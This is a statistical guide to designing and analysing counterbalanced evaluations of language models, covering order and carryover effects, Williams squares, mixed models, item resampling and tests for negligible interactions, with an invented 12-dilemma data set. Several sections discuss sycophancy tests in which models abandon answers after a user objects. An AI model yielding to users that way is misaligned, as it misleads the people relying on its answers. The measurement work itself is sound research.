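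Asking the same judge more often is unlikely to help, because its errors repeat. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

People do not have to read every flipped pair. If they read a random 20 of the 40 and the evaluator applies the result to the rest, the standard error of the overall win rate is about 2.8 percentage points. With 10 pairs, it is about 4.8 points. Both figures assume that readers always give the same verdict on the same pair, which may not be true of the closest ones. In a small check by Soumik, two people compared 30 pairs of formatted and plain responses with the same content and agreed on only 53%. For pairs like these, several people should read each pair in both orders, and a tie may be the right answer.

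## Carryover from earlier questions and texts

Carryover is the effect of earlier questions and answers on later ones in the same conversation. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives an example from a Gallup poll of September 1997. Half of the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half answered in the opposite order. The share who said yes for Clinton was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second. Gore's share fell from 68% when first to 60% when second. Gore therefore led by 18 points in first answers and by 3 in second answers.

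### Equal and unequal carryover

The usual remedy is to ask A before B in half of the runs and B before A in the rest, then average the scores. Averaging gives the right difference between A and B if coming second changes both scores by the same amount. The first row of the table uses scores from *Carryover Effects*, an online statistics lesson, and the second row changes one of them.

| Case | A first | A second | B first | B second | A − B, first answers | A − B, averaged |
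|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal carryover | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Unequal carryover | 8 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gallup (A is Gore, B is Clinton) | 68% | 60% | 50% | 57% | 18 points | 10.5 points |

If a question's shift is the change in its answer when it moves from first to second place, then:

averaged difference = difference between first answers + (shift in A − shift in B) / 2

In the second row, A changes the answer to B by 6 and B changes the answer to A by 2, so the average is off by 2. Psychologists call this asymmetrical transfer, and Poulton and Freeman warned in 1966 that it can distort experiments with balanced orders. In the Gallup poll, the two shifts had opposite signs, and the averaged lead of 10.5 points doesn't match the lead in either the first answers or the second ones.

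Two sequences also cannot show why the second answers changed, because they yield four means for five unknowns: the levels of the two answers on their own, the effect of coming second, the effect of A on B, and the effect of B on A. Clinton's 7-point gain and Gore's 8-point loss could come entirely from carryover, or from a 3-point loss for whichever question comes second combined with carryover of +10 points for Clinton and −5 for Gore.

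Medical researchers face the same problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes two drugs in turn. Penn State's *Crossover Designs* says such a trial needs a washout period long enough for the first drug to wear off. In 1965, Grizzle proposed testing for unequal carryover and using only the first period's data if the test found any. Statisticians later advised against this two-stage procedure, partly because the test often misses carryover large enough to matter.

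An evaluator of a language model doesn't need such a test. The first answer in each sequence comes from an empty context, so it already shows how the model answers that question on its own. The second answers can help measure carryover, but only with further conditions. *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* adds a third period that repeats one of the treatments. Repeating a question works less well with a model, because its earlier answer is still in the context. Asking B after an unrelated question is a better addition, since it shows how much of the shift in B's answer comes from having any earlier conversation.

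### Sequences of more than two questions

With more questions, the evaluator can arrange them in a balanced Latin square, just as with answer options (for example ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB). Williams (1949) showed how to construct these designs in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. They need n sequences for n items if n is even, and 2n if n is odd. When n is even, the first sequence is 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on, alternating between the two ends of the list. Each later sequence adds 1 to every number in the previous one, except that n goes back to 1.

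A Williams square reduces the error from unequal carryover but does not eliminate it, because no item ever follows itself. If each item changes whatever comes next by a fixed amount, then:

error in A − B = (carryover from B − carryover from A) / n

The error is half the difference in carryover with two questions, as in the table above, and a tenth of the difference with ten. But if B is more sensitive than A to whatever precedes it, adding sequences does not shrink the error. Williams intended the designs for estimating carryover and adjusting the results for it, which requires more than a plain average.

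The square also balances only first-order carryover, the effect of the item directly before. In the four orders above, A followed by B comes directly before D but never directly before C, so the design can't measure any effect of that pair on C. According to *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950), balancing every pair of preceding items takes n(n − 1) sequences, or 12 for four items and 90 for ten. This limit matters for language models because their context normally contains all the earlier questions.

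Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a Williams square within a single prompt. They asked 16 models to interpret 15 psychotherapy cases, each time choosing from a list of ten therapeutic frameworks. They put the list in ten balanced orders and ran each order three times per case. Because the frameworks were options rather than successive questions, the square balanced how often each framework came directly before each of the others in the list.

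Every model saw the same orders, so comparisons between models were fair. Comparing the whole group with a single model was harder. On a measure of the effective number of distinct texts in a set, 16 texts from different models scored 1.69 and 16 texts from one model scored 1.43. The texts from different models all came from the same order, but the single model's texts came from several orders, which may have made them more varied. Each model had only three runs per order, too few to repeat the measurement with the order fixed.

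### The QQ equality

In the Gallup poll, the share of people who gave different answers about Clinton and Gore was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, even though both ratings had moved. This is an example of the QQ (quantum question) equality. For two yes/no questions, it states:

probability that the answers differ, A then B = probability that they differ, B then A

Wang and colleagues found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. It comes from a model of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, but Kang proves that simple repetition produces it too. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If the probabilities of "yes" to A and B on their own are a and b, then:

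probability that the answers differ = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Exchanging a and b doesn't change the share of people who answer the two questions differently, so that share is the same in either order. The answers still show carryover, because asking A first moves the probability of "yes" to B by r(a − b). In the Gallup poll, an r of 0.4 would reproduce both shifts to within a point, but 30% of people would then answer the two questions differently, rather than the actual 22%, so this simple version is not the full explanation. The equality between orders generally fails if people repeat "yes" more readily than "no".

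Kang tested the equality on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. For each question order, Kang recorded the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question, then placed each answer in the conversation and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given that first answer yields the probability of every combination. For the 13 pairs with lettered answers, Kang averaged over both ways of assigning the letters A and B.

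Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02, and 13 violated it. But 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning more than half of the measured answers had a probability above 0.99. When answers are this certain, the probability that they differ is close to 0 or 1 in each order. A single answer that flips with the order can then produce a difference of almost 1, which reveals little about how the model arrives at its answers. When the model was asked to respond as a survey participant from the year of the poll, seven of eight pairs were still saturated.

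Averaging over letter assignments also hid large effects. On one pair, the difference between orders was −0.56 with one letter assignment and +0.92 with the other, for an average of +0.18. On four pairs, the equality held under only one of the two assignments.

Order can have an effect even when the equality holds. On another pair, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.39 and "no" to both with probability 0.61 when A came first. When B came first, it always answered "no" to both. The two answers never differed in either order, so the equality held exactly, even though the order changed each question's "yes" rate by 39 percentage points.

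### A history of earlier verdicts

Evaluators sometimes have a model judge many items in one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how the earlier verdicts affect the next one, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each of the 63 items appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. The table shows the change in the share of a target answer compared with an empty context.

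| Earlier verdicts | Target answer | Average change in its share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −11.3 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | "no" | −10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +5.3 points |

Temkit reads the negative figures as a push toward "no" and concludes that models drift toward rejection, but by the study's own definition they mean that "no" became less common. Other results in the study support the definition's reading. In an empty context, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 and 0.14 on the code items, so their "no" rate had little room to rise. Yet their scores after a balanced history of 50 judgments were −0.30 and −0.45. When Temkit read these models' probabilities directly, "yes" was more likely after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. The direction of the effect is therefore doubtful, and this study alone does not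 justify correcting for a drift toward "no".

A history with balanced verdicts moved answers almost as much as a mostly "no" one, so balancing did not restore the answers the models gave with an empty context. When Temkit replaced the 50 judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama. Most of the carryover therefore came from the earlier judgments rather than from simply having a prior conversation.

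The most common answer differed from the most common answer in an empty context in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each figure is based on ten draws, but repeated answers in an empty context agreed about 97% of the time. Answers shifted most on items where a model was uncertain, by an average of 13.5 points, compared with 4.1 points on items where it always gave the same answer.

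Five earlier judgments had about the same average effect as 50. Temkit also placed five mostly "no" judgments at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced history of 50, and found shifts of 0.36 to 0.39. But the same two models shifted by an average of 0.375 after a balanced history alone, so the five added judgments may have had no effect. The similar shifts therefore don't establish that the distance of an earlier question is irrelevant, a finding that would undermine designs that balance only the preceding item.

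If separate contexts are too expensive, Temkit recommends mixing items that deserve "yes" with items that deserve "no". In a test where three models judged 21 items in one conversation, the "no" rate rose steadily when good items came first and bad ones last, but not when they were mixed. Much of that rise would have happened even without carryover, because the items got worse. On average, answers in the mixed order also moved further from those given in an empty context (0.46 standard deviations, against 0.07 in the sorted order), although shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the sorted order.

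### Order checks in sycophancy tests

To test sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, an evaluator asks a question, objects to the model's answer and asks again. The first answer can influence the second even without an objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore replayed each conversation with and without the objection, keeping everything else identical. They ran about 760,000 replays on 11 models.

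The first answer strongly influenced the next one. Huang and Zhang took moral questions on which a model usually gave one answer but sometimes the other, and replayed conversations that contained the less common answer. If the models had answered afresh, they would have switched 79% of the time. With the earlier answer in the context and no objection, they switched only about 33% of the time. Comparing answers after an objection with fresh answers would therefore have mixed the effect of the objection with the effect of the earlier answer.

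The order of the options in the first question had little lasting influence. When Huang and Zhang reversed that order and kept the first answer unchanged, the effect of an objection changed detectably in 5 of 60 comparisons, and never by more than 8.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about three such results.

The order of options within the final question mattered more, mainly for GPT-5 mini. This model favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it replied freely, but the last-listed one by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and by 12.9 points in lettered choices. On average over the three formats, it favoured the last option by about 7 points, which hides the opposite preference in free replies.

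Objections also changed how often models said "yes". In arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang asked two opposite yes/no questions about the same result, so a consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one. After a fairly confident contrary opinion, the combined "yes" rate fell by 13.5 points. A bias measured before the objection would therefore be the wrong correction to apply afterwards. Huang and Zhang average over the two questions but note that part of the bias remains when either answer is already at 0% or 100%.

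### Printed order and a "recent" label

The last text in a conversation is usually also the newest information, so a model may follow it because of its position or because it is more up to date. Fitch separated these two explanations in Gemma 4 with a crossed design, using an older "Official Guideline" and a newer "Team Update". The model's preference for the newer document was about four times as strong, in log-odds, as its preference for the document printed first.

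In the usual order, with the older document first, the two effects oppose each other. Based on Fitch's estimates, the probability of the recent document's word is about 69% when that document comes second and 79% when it comes first. An evaluator who tested only the usual order would underestimate how strongly the model favors recent information.

The "recent" label does not measure recency alone, because the competing document was also the official one and the body texts reinforced the headings. Replacing neutral headings with these also weakened the preference for the first document, by 0.315 in log-odds when the two body texts were identical apart from the recommended word. When the texts were worded differently, the reduction was 0.153, and its 95% interval includes zero.

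### A fresh context or a running conversation

Asking every question in a fresh context removes carryover completely, which is not possible in human surveys. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that telling the model to disregard earlier text does not remove carryover completely. The study asked two models to make 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender.

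The table shows the average absolute distance, in log-odds of "yes", from the answer the model gave when it had never seen those details.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Details included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told to ignore the details | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Shown a version without them and told to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

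None of the instructions recreated a fresh context. Each one moved the log-odds of the answers further from their fresh-context values, although some reduced the average differences between groups. A change in log-odds does not always change the final answer.

Fresh contexts are appropriate for questionnaires, multiple-choice tests and comparisons of two texts, where each answer should depend only on its own item. They are unsuitable for evaluating how a model behaves in conversation. A sycophancy test needs the earlier exchange because it measures that exchange's influence. If a product reviews ten files in one conversation, the model gives its tenth verdict after nine others, and a fresh-context score may not predict that verdict. In such cases, the evaluator should use realistic sequences and report results by place in the conversation.

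When both situations matter, the evaluator can ask the same question B in a fresh context, after unrelated questions, and after question A with each possible answer to A filled in. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of having a history. Comparing the answers to B after "yes" and after "no" to A shows how much the earlier answer matters. If B changes by the same amount after both, question A itself is the more likely cause.

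## Testing for interactions and reporting the result

An evaluator who has run every item in both orders can check whether to trust the average before publishing it. Every step uses the invented data set below. A model chose between two courses of action, X and Y, in 12 dilemmas. The evaluator fixed the two topics before the run and drew 20 answers per order at a temperature of 1. The first option was always labelled A, so "order" here means position and letter together.

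| Item | Topic | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Preference | Bias | Bias in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.65 |
| 2 | work | 18 | 14 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| 3 | work | 13 | 5 | 0.45 | +0.20 | +0.86 |
| 4 | work | 10 | 6 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.42 |
| 5 | work | 19 | 3 | 0.55 | +0.40 | +2.34 |
| 6 | work | 12 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | family | 8 | 14 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.63 |
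| 8 | family | 5 | 13 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.86 |
| 9 | family | 14 | 18 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| 10 | family | 6 | 10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| 11 | family | 9 | 11 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 12 | family | 7 | 15 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.86 |

The preference is the average of the two shares, and the bias is half their difference. The last column is half the difference between the two log-odds.

### Keep every cell

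Option order strongly affected the model's answers, but in opposite directions on the work and family dilemmas. On the work dilemmas, the model chose X in 72.5% of answers when X came first and 40.8% when it came second. On the family dilemmas, the shares were 40.8% and 67.5%. These effects nearly cancelled in the average over all 12 items, where the shares were 56.7% and 54.2%, a gap of 2.5 points.

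The two verdicts on each pair cannot be recovered from totals. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the guide to a software package for comparing texts, describes a 2025 experiment whose significance test wrongly treated the two presentations of each pair as independent. The package now has a better test, but its developers kept only the totals, so they cannot apply it to the old verdicts.

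Flip rates are not enough either, because they don't show whether the model favors one position. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one political science study and 8.5% in another. The model favored the second statement by 0.036 in probability in the first study but had almost no position bias (0.003) in the other. Repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so randomness explains few of these flips.

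### Whether the bias varies by more than chance

Some variation between items is just sampling noise. A share p from n draws has variance p(1 − p)/n, and halving the difference between two shares divides the sum of their variances by four:

variance of one item's bias = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (4n)

With 20 draws per order and both probabilities at 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimated bias is 0.079. A bias of 0.15 on a single item is therefore weak evidence, because it is less than two standard deviations from zero.

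Together, the 12 items provide much stronger evidence. The formula gives an average noise variance of 0.0050, while the variance of the 12 biases is 0.0332, almost seven times as large. The sum of the biases' squared distances from their mean, divided by 0.0050, is 73. If all items had the same bias, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 19.7 only 5% of the time. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.0282, so the true biases have a standard deviation of about 0.17 around an average of 0.01.

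The chi-squared approximation is poor when many shares are near 0 or 1. The evaluator can then simulate answers from a model with the same bias on every item and count how often the simulated biases vary across items at least as much as the observed ones.

With 5 draws per order, the noise would have a standard deviation of up to 0.16, about as large as the real variation. One remedy is a beta-binomial model, which pools information across items by treating each item's true probability as a draw from a common distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) builds on such models for evaluations with small budgets. The noise formula doesn't apply at a temperature of 0.

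### A logistic model with item slopes

The test shows that the bias varies but not why, or whether the variation would vanish on another scale. A logistic mixed model addresses both questions:

log-odds of X on item i = α + γ × topic + aᵢ + (β + δ × topic + bᵢ) × order

Order is +1 when X comes first and −1 when it comes second. Topic is +1 for work and −1 for family. The part outside the brackets is the preference, which the term aᵢ allows to differ between items. The part inside the brackets is the bias on that item, which consists of an average bias β, a topic difference δ, and the item's own deviation bᵢ, which statisticians call a random slope. In the R package lme4, the formula is `cbind(x, 20 - x) ~ order * topic + (1 + order | item)`.

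Averaging the last column of the data table gives rough estimates. The bias averages +0.82 on work items and −0.61 on family items, so β is about 0.11 and δ about 0.72. A fitted model would give less weight to item 5 because its log-odds are very imprecise.

The evaluator should then compare the biases in probability and in log-odds. Items 1 and 2 have different biases in probability (0.15 and 0.10) but nearly the same bias in log-odds (0.65 and 0.67), so changing the scale nearly removes that difference. The bias also changes direction between topics, and no change of scale removes that. To report the model's results in percentages, it is best to calculate each item's predicted probability in each order and average those, because converting the average log-odds to a probability gives a different number.

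Topic also explains most of the variation. Among the family items, the biases vary slightly less than noise alone would produce (0.0037 against 0.0053). Among the work items without item 5, the figures are 0.0055 and 0.0052. Item 5 is the exception, with the model picking whichever option came first in 36 of 40 answers.

Without bᵢ, the model would assume that every item within a topic has the same bias in log-odds. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) models multiple-choice answers with a similar assumption, that each language model has one preference for each position, whatever the content. A statistical model with that assumption would find almost no position effect in the 12 dilemmas. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of medical decisions in disasters, used an early mixed model of this kind. It let the differences between language models vary by question, but not the effect of the prompt, so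 it may have overstated the precision of its estimate of the prompt's effect.

The same model works with judges in place of topics. Zhang and colleagues estimated the position effects of three judges on the same set of summaries at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second response. Their average of −1.0 overstates the effect for the first two judges and understates it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

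Coefficients from such models are easy to misread when factor levels are coded 0 and 1, because a factor's "main effect" is then its effect where the other factor is coded 0. In Temkit's study of earlier verdicts, a history of mostly "yes" answers had a coefficient of +0.200 on the bias score, which is its effect on ambiguous items, the baseline. The interaction with clearly bad items was −0.196, so the effect on those items was close to zero. Coding the levels −1 and +1 instead makes the main effect an average over both levels of the other factor.

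### Resample items, since repeated calls do not add items

The average bias in the invented data is 0.0125. If we count only the uncertainty from the draws, its standard error is 0.020 and the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to +0.05. But a different set of 12 dilemmas would have had different biases, and including that uncertainty raises the standard error to 0.053 and widens the interval to between −0.10 and +0.13. Even unlimited draws on the same dilemmas would only reduce that standard error to 0.048.

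A bootstrap can produce the wider interval for almost any statistic. The evaluator draws six work items and six family items at random with replacement, keeps all 40 answers of each drawn item together, recalculates the statistic and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With so few items, a bootstrap interval tends to be slightly too narrow, so the figures here come from the t distribution. The difference in bias between topics is 0.29, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.44.

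The narrow interval suits a claim about these 12 dilemmas, and the wide one a claim about dilemmas in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

Evaluators often publish the narrow interval but still make the general claim. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for command-line agents. Its published intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

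Effect sizes calculated from reruns can be very misleading. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used three whole runs per condition as its data points, and its standardised effect sizes exceeded 30 because the runs hardly differed from each other. The paper warns against reading them as ordinary effect sizes and recommends comparing answers on the 5,000 individual problems instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise favours confidence intervals on differences within items, because anything that makes an item easy or hard under both conditions cancels out.

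### How much data an interaction needs

Interactions usually need far more data than main effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the cost in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N independent answers, each with standard deviation σ, divide evenly over a two-by-two design. A main effect compares two halves of the data, and an interaction compares two differences between quarters:

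standard error of main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data. The first three rows of the table are Gelman's examples, and the last is the invented data set.

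| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, relative to main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| +32 | −27 | 2.5 | 58 | under 1% |

An evaluator who tests for crossovers can therefore detect them with relatively little data, but mild interactions require much more. A study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. Similarly, the blog Data Colada estimates that if a study of 100 people finds an effect, it takes about 800 people to show that a second condition weakens that effect by 70%.

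To claim that an order effect differs between two prompts, an evaluator has to test the difference itself. A common mistake is to infer a difference because the effect is significant under one prompt and non-significant under the other. As Data Colada points out, the two effects may be nearly equal, with p-values just either side of the threshold.

An evaluator can also use the invented data to plan a larger study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in bias between two topics, the evaluator needs a standard error of 0.10/2.8. Within topics, the biases have a variance of about 0.0060 from real differences between items, plus 0.0050 from noise with 20 draws per order.

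| Draws per order | Items per topic | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 820 |
| 20 | 18 | 1,440 |
| 40 | 14 | 2,240 |

Adding new items is a better use of calls than taking more draws per item. However, the work of writing good items usually limits how many the evaluator can add, and with only 5 draws per item, the evaluator learns little about any single one.

### Testing many interactions

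Five factors have ten two-way interactions. If none is real and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A good protocol therefore specifies a few interactions in advance and corrects for the number tested. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) included one interaction in its main tests and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It labelled separate analyses of individual benchmarks as exploratory.

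Choosing the groups after seeing the results is worse, as the invented data show. There are 462 ways to split 12 items into two groups of six, and the split into work and family gives the largest difference in average bias. If topic had nothing to do with bias, a split chosen beforehand would have only a 1 in 462 chance of giving the largest difference. But some split always gives the largest difference, so an evaluator who found this one by sorting the biases would have no evidence that topic affects bias. The next step would be to write new work and family dilemmas and test those.

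### Showing that an interaction is small

A non-significant interaction isn't evidence that the effects are additive. With few items, even a large interaction will usually fail to reach significance. *Testing for negligible interaction* (Cribbie, Ragoonanan and Counsell, 2016) therefore proposes testing directly whether the interaction is too small to matter.

Showing that an interaction is negligible requires a margin, the smallest interaction that would change a decision. An equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the interaction is at or above the margin and one against the hypothesis that it is at or below minus the margin. If both reject at the 5% level, we can conclude that the interaction is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin.

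Suppose the evaluator decides that a change of 0.05 in the average bias would matter, then reruns the 12 dilemmas with a new page layout. The bias changes by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. This is far from statistically significant, but the 90% interval runs from −0.04 to +0.06, so the evaluator can't rule out a change that matters. With 48 dilemmas and a standard error of 0.015, the interval for the same change would run from −0.015 to +0.035, and the evaluator could call the change negligible.

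*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) studies position effects in a sycophancy test. When Qwen3-4B answered freely, 196 items were enough to show that the effect of position was smaller than 4.5 percentage points. In a multiple-choice version with fewer items, the estimate was −7.8 points with a bound of 15.2, which the paper reports as unresolved rather than null.

An evaluator who wants to report "no meaningful interaction" has to say first how large an interaction would be meaningful, and give a reason for that margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support, so the researchers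 don't have to choose one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the same calculation but treats the result as a bound on the effect, not as a finding of equivalence. This more cautious reading is the right one, because every data set supports some margin if it is wide enough.

When a factor has more than two levels, a small average interaction isn't enough to show that the whole interaction is negligible. According to R Documentation's *neg.intcat {negligible}*, the software for the test by Cribbie and colleagues classifies the whole interaction as negligible only if every two-by-two part of it is. Opposite changes on different items can also cancel in the average, so a claim of additivity needs an upper limit on how much the change varies between items. The item bootstrap can provide that limit.

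### Variance components

When an evaluation has many factors, testing each interaction separately becomes unwieldy. An alternative is to estimate how much variance each factor and interaction contributes, then decide which ones to average over. Messing does this in two stages. A small pilot crosses all the factors, and a mixed model estimates the variance components. The evaluator then projects the error of any larger design. In shortened form, for N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats:

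variance of the mean = item/N + prompt/V + judge/M + (item × judge)/(NM) + (prompt × judge)/(VM) + noise/(NVMR)

Each name stands for a variance component. Repeats divide only the last term, so they can't reduce the error from having a single judge.

Messing applied the method to 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judge models. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and the item × judge interaction contributed another 16.7%. The prompt's wording contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%. Anyone who averaged over judges before comparing prompts would have concluded that wording made almost no difference. Using three prompts and three judges, without repeats, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Five prompts and eight repeats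 cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

Messing's model has no separate term for option order. It makes sense to add order as a fixed factor in a counterbalanced evaluation, along with its interactions with items and judges, but to check the arrangements for faults first. On MMLU, one of Messing's five prompts lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance attributed to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

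A pilot also needs at least two answers in each cell. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate school lessons, with one rating for every combination of model, prompt, rubric item and lesson. They prove that such a design cannot separate the four-way interaction from noise, because only the sum of the two remains after accounting for lower-order effects. An interaction variance of 0.04 with no noise fits the data exactly as well as an interaction variance of 0.01 with a noise variance of 0.03. Hardy and Kim therefore report the two as one variance component, which was the largest at about 24%.

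With R answers per cell, the variance within cells estimates the noise. The variance between cell means that lower-order effects don't explain is the interaction plus the noise divided by R, so subtracting the noise term gives an estimate of the interaction. Even in simpler designs, an evaluator with only one answer per item and order cannot tell a bias that varies between items from an unreliable model. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each altered prompt once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity, up to half of a model's variance in correctness, as an upper bound.

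### Two weak practices

An analysis can include every combination of factors and still fail to measure their interaction. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave models each other's written reasoning and measured how much of the variation in results came from the model and how much from the text. Their analysis was additive, so any interaction between model and text was counted in the residual. They argue that the residual was small, "often under 10%", and that their conclusions therefore hold.

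This is true of their main result on accuracy. On one dataset, the completed reasoning explained 99.5% of the variation and the residual was 0.4%. But the residual for accuracy reached 23.8% partway through the reasoning on another dataset. Their second conclusion, that the text has little influence on how models rank the possible answers, is less secure. On the first dataset, the text explained 13.1% of the variation in ranking and the residual was 15.7%. If most of that residual is interaction, the text matters about twice as much as the additive analysis suggests, in ways that depend on the model. Resampling the questions would show how much of the residual is noise.

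Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, did look for interactions, but mislabelled what they found. They tested every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems. For each combination of three constraints, they subtracted the baseline and the three separate effects from the result and called the remainder a three-way interaction. That remainder still contains three two-way interactions. Writing Y with the active constraints in brackets, the actual three-way interaction is:

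Y(f,p,u) − Y(f,p) − Y(f,u) − Y(p,u) + Y(f) + Y(p) + Y(u) − Y(none)

For GPT-4o-mini, Jadhav and colleagues report an average three-way interaction of −7.6 points, but this figure doesn't subtract the pairwise interactions. Their average can be calculated from the published results. The 12 combinations of two constraints averaged 79.3% correct, about 2.6 points below the 81.9% expected if the effects were additive. Each combination of three constraints contains three pairs, which together account for about 7.7 points. After subtracting these, the average three-way interaction is close to zero.

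The practical warning still holds, because tests of single constraints did overestimate how well this model would handle several at once. But the correction changes the advice, because testing pairs would have revealed the problem. The eight combinations also don't confirm the result independently, because the same baseline enters each remainder twice. If that baseline were 2 points too low by chance, all eight would look 4 points worse.

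### What to report

The table shows what to do with each result.

| Result | How to recognise it | What to report | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction found, large ones ruled out | The 90% interval lies inside the margin, and biases vary little between items | The average and the margin | None for these conditions |
| No interaction found, question unresolved | The interval crosses the margin | The average, the interval and the word "unresolved" | Add items |
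| Removable interaction | Biases differ in size in percentages but agree in log-odds | Percentages for each order, and log-odds when comparing strength of preference | Check that few answers are near 0% or 100% |
| Crossover | The direction of the bias depends on the item or on another factor | Separate results for each group and order | Confirm the grouping on new items |
| Lock | The model gives the same letter in both orders, on more items than the chance floor | The share of locked items, with no preference claimed for them | Vary letter and position separately, or offer a tie |

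In the invented data, the order effect reverses between topics (a crossover), and on item 5 the model seems to choose by position rather than content. A fair summary would be: "The model chose X in 55% of answers. On work dilemmas, it chose X in 73% of answers when X came first and 41% when X came second. On family dilemmas, the figures were 41% and 68%. On one work dilemma, it chose the first option in 36 of 40 answers, so we don't claim a preference on that item."

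A report on a counterbalanced evaluation should include:

1. the exact prompts, the arrangements used, and which features moved together
2. the number of items, the draws per cell and the temperature
3. results for each arrangement as well as the average, with refusals and invalid answers counted separately
4. the spread of the bias over items, after subtracting sampling noise
5. the scale of the analysis, and whether the conclusion changes on the other scale
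6. intervals from resampling items, or a statement that the claim covers only these items
7. the interactions named in advance, the number tested, and the margin for calling one negligible
8. a file with the counts for every item and cell
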